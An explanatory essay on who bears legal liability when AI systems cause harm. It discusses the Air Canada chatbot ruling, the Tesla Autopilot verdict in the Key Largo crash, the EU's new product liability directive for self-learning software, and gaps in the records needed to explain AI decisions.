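When no outsider checks a system before launch, a judge may be the first to examine it. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. But the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

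Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to know that one part of its website was more reliable than another. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

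The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. A company that uses software to communicate with customers is responsible for the information they receive. But the case is a weak deterrent. If a chatbot misled 10,000 customers in the same way and each lost about C$650, their losses would total about C$6.5 million. If one in 100 sued and won, the airline would pay about C$65,000. Shavell's second condition, that victims must be likely to sue, often isn't met when the harms are small.

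### The verdict against Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode part of the system, and he accepted that he should have been watching the road. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and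 added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal, and a higher court could still reduce or reverse the award.

This verdict divided responsibility between the driver and the company that designed the system, whereas after Uber's crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged only the safety operator. The verdict also treated the operating envelope as part of the design, so the maker of a system that is safe only on motorways may have to stop people from using it elsewhere.

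The case took more than six years from crash to verdict. By then Tesla had updated its software many times, so the jury judged a version that most drivers no longer used. A court can compensate victims of an adaptive system, and may change how a company designs the next one, but it usually can't intervene before a fault spreads.

### Liability for software that keeps learning

The EU is about to make such claims easier. Its new product liability directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under rules from 1985. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that anyone was careless. Victims can therefore receive compensation even when the responsibility gap is real and nobody deserves blame.

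Suppose a company sells an insulin pump in January 2027 whose software learns its wearer's habits. In 2029 the pump gives the wearer a dangerous dose because the software has learned a bad pattern. Under the 1985 rules, the maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the pump. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control, and a maker that can still send updates counts as having control. Judges must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

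If an update or continued learning substantially changes a product, the law treats it as newly marketed, which restarts the ten-year period after which claims normally expire. A maker can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product, although member states may limit this defence.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to personal property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't have helped Moffatt, and it won't help a job applicant rejected by faulty hiring software. People with such claims will have to rely on contract, consumer or discrimination law.

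### When nobody has the records

Winning or defending any of these cases requires finding out what the system did. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that European law increasingly makes clear which organisation must explain an AI decision, but that organisation often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the settings that shaped the answer.

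Suppose a lender's software refuses a mortgage in March, and the applicant challenges the decision in September.

| What the lender needs to know | Record | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model assessed the application | Version number and update history | The model's developer |
| What instructions and documents the model received | Full prompt and retrieved files | The software vendor |
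| How close the applicant came to approval | Score and cut-off on that day | The vendor or the lender |
| What the applicant submitted | Application form | The lender |
| Whether an employee reviewed the refusal | Staff notes | The lender |

The lender must give the applicant an explanation but may have only the last two or three records. If the developer has since replaced the model, rerunning the application will show the current model's result, which may differ from the original.

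Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, companies will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. But someone with a product claim generally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable. A company that deletes its logs as soon as the Act allows could lose the evidence two and a half years before the claim arrives.

The new liability directive partly deals with this. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses. The order covers only evidence at the company's disposal, so a company might be tempted to keep less of it. To limit that risk, a court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

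Sometimes a company has the records and doesn't produce them. After the Key Largo crash, the car sent data about the collision to Tesla within minutes. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it didn't have the key data, until an expert they hired recovered traces of it from the car's computer. Tesla then found the file on its own servers and denied hiding it deliberately. Few rejected mortgage applicants could afford such an expert.

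A lender can check for this problem before launch by picking one refusal from the trial run, waiting a month, and asking its suppliers to show which version of the system made the decision, what data it received and why the score fell below the cut-off. Suppliers who can't show this after a month are unlikely to manage it in court three years later.
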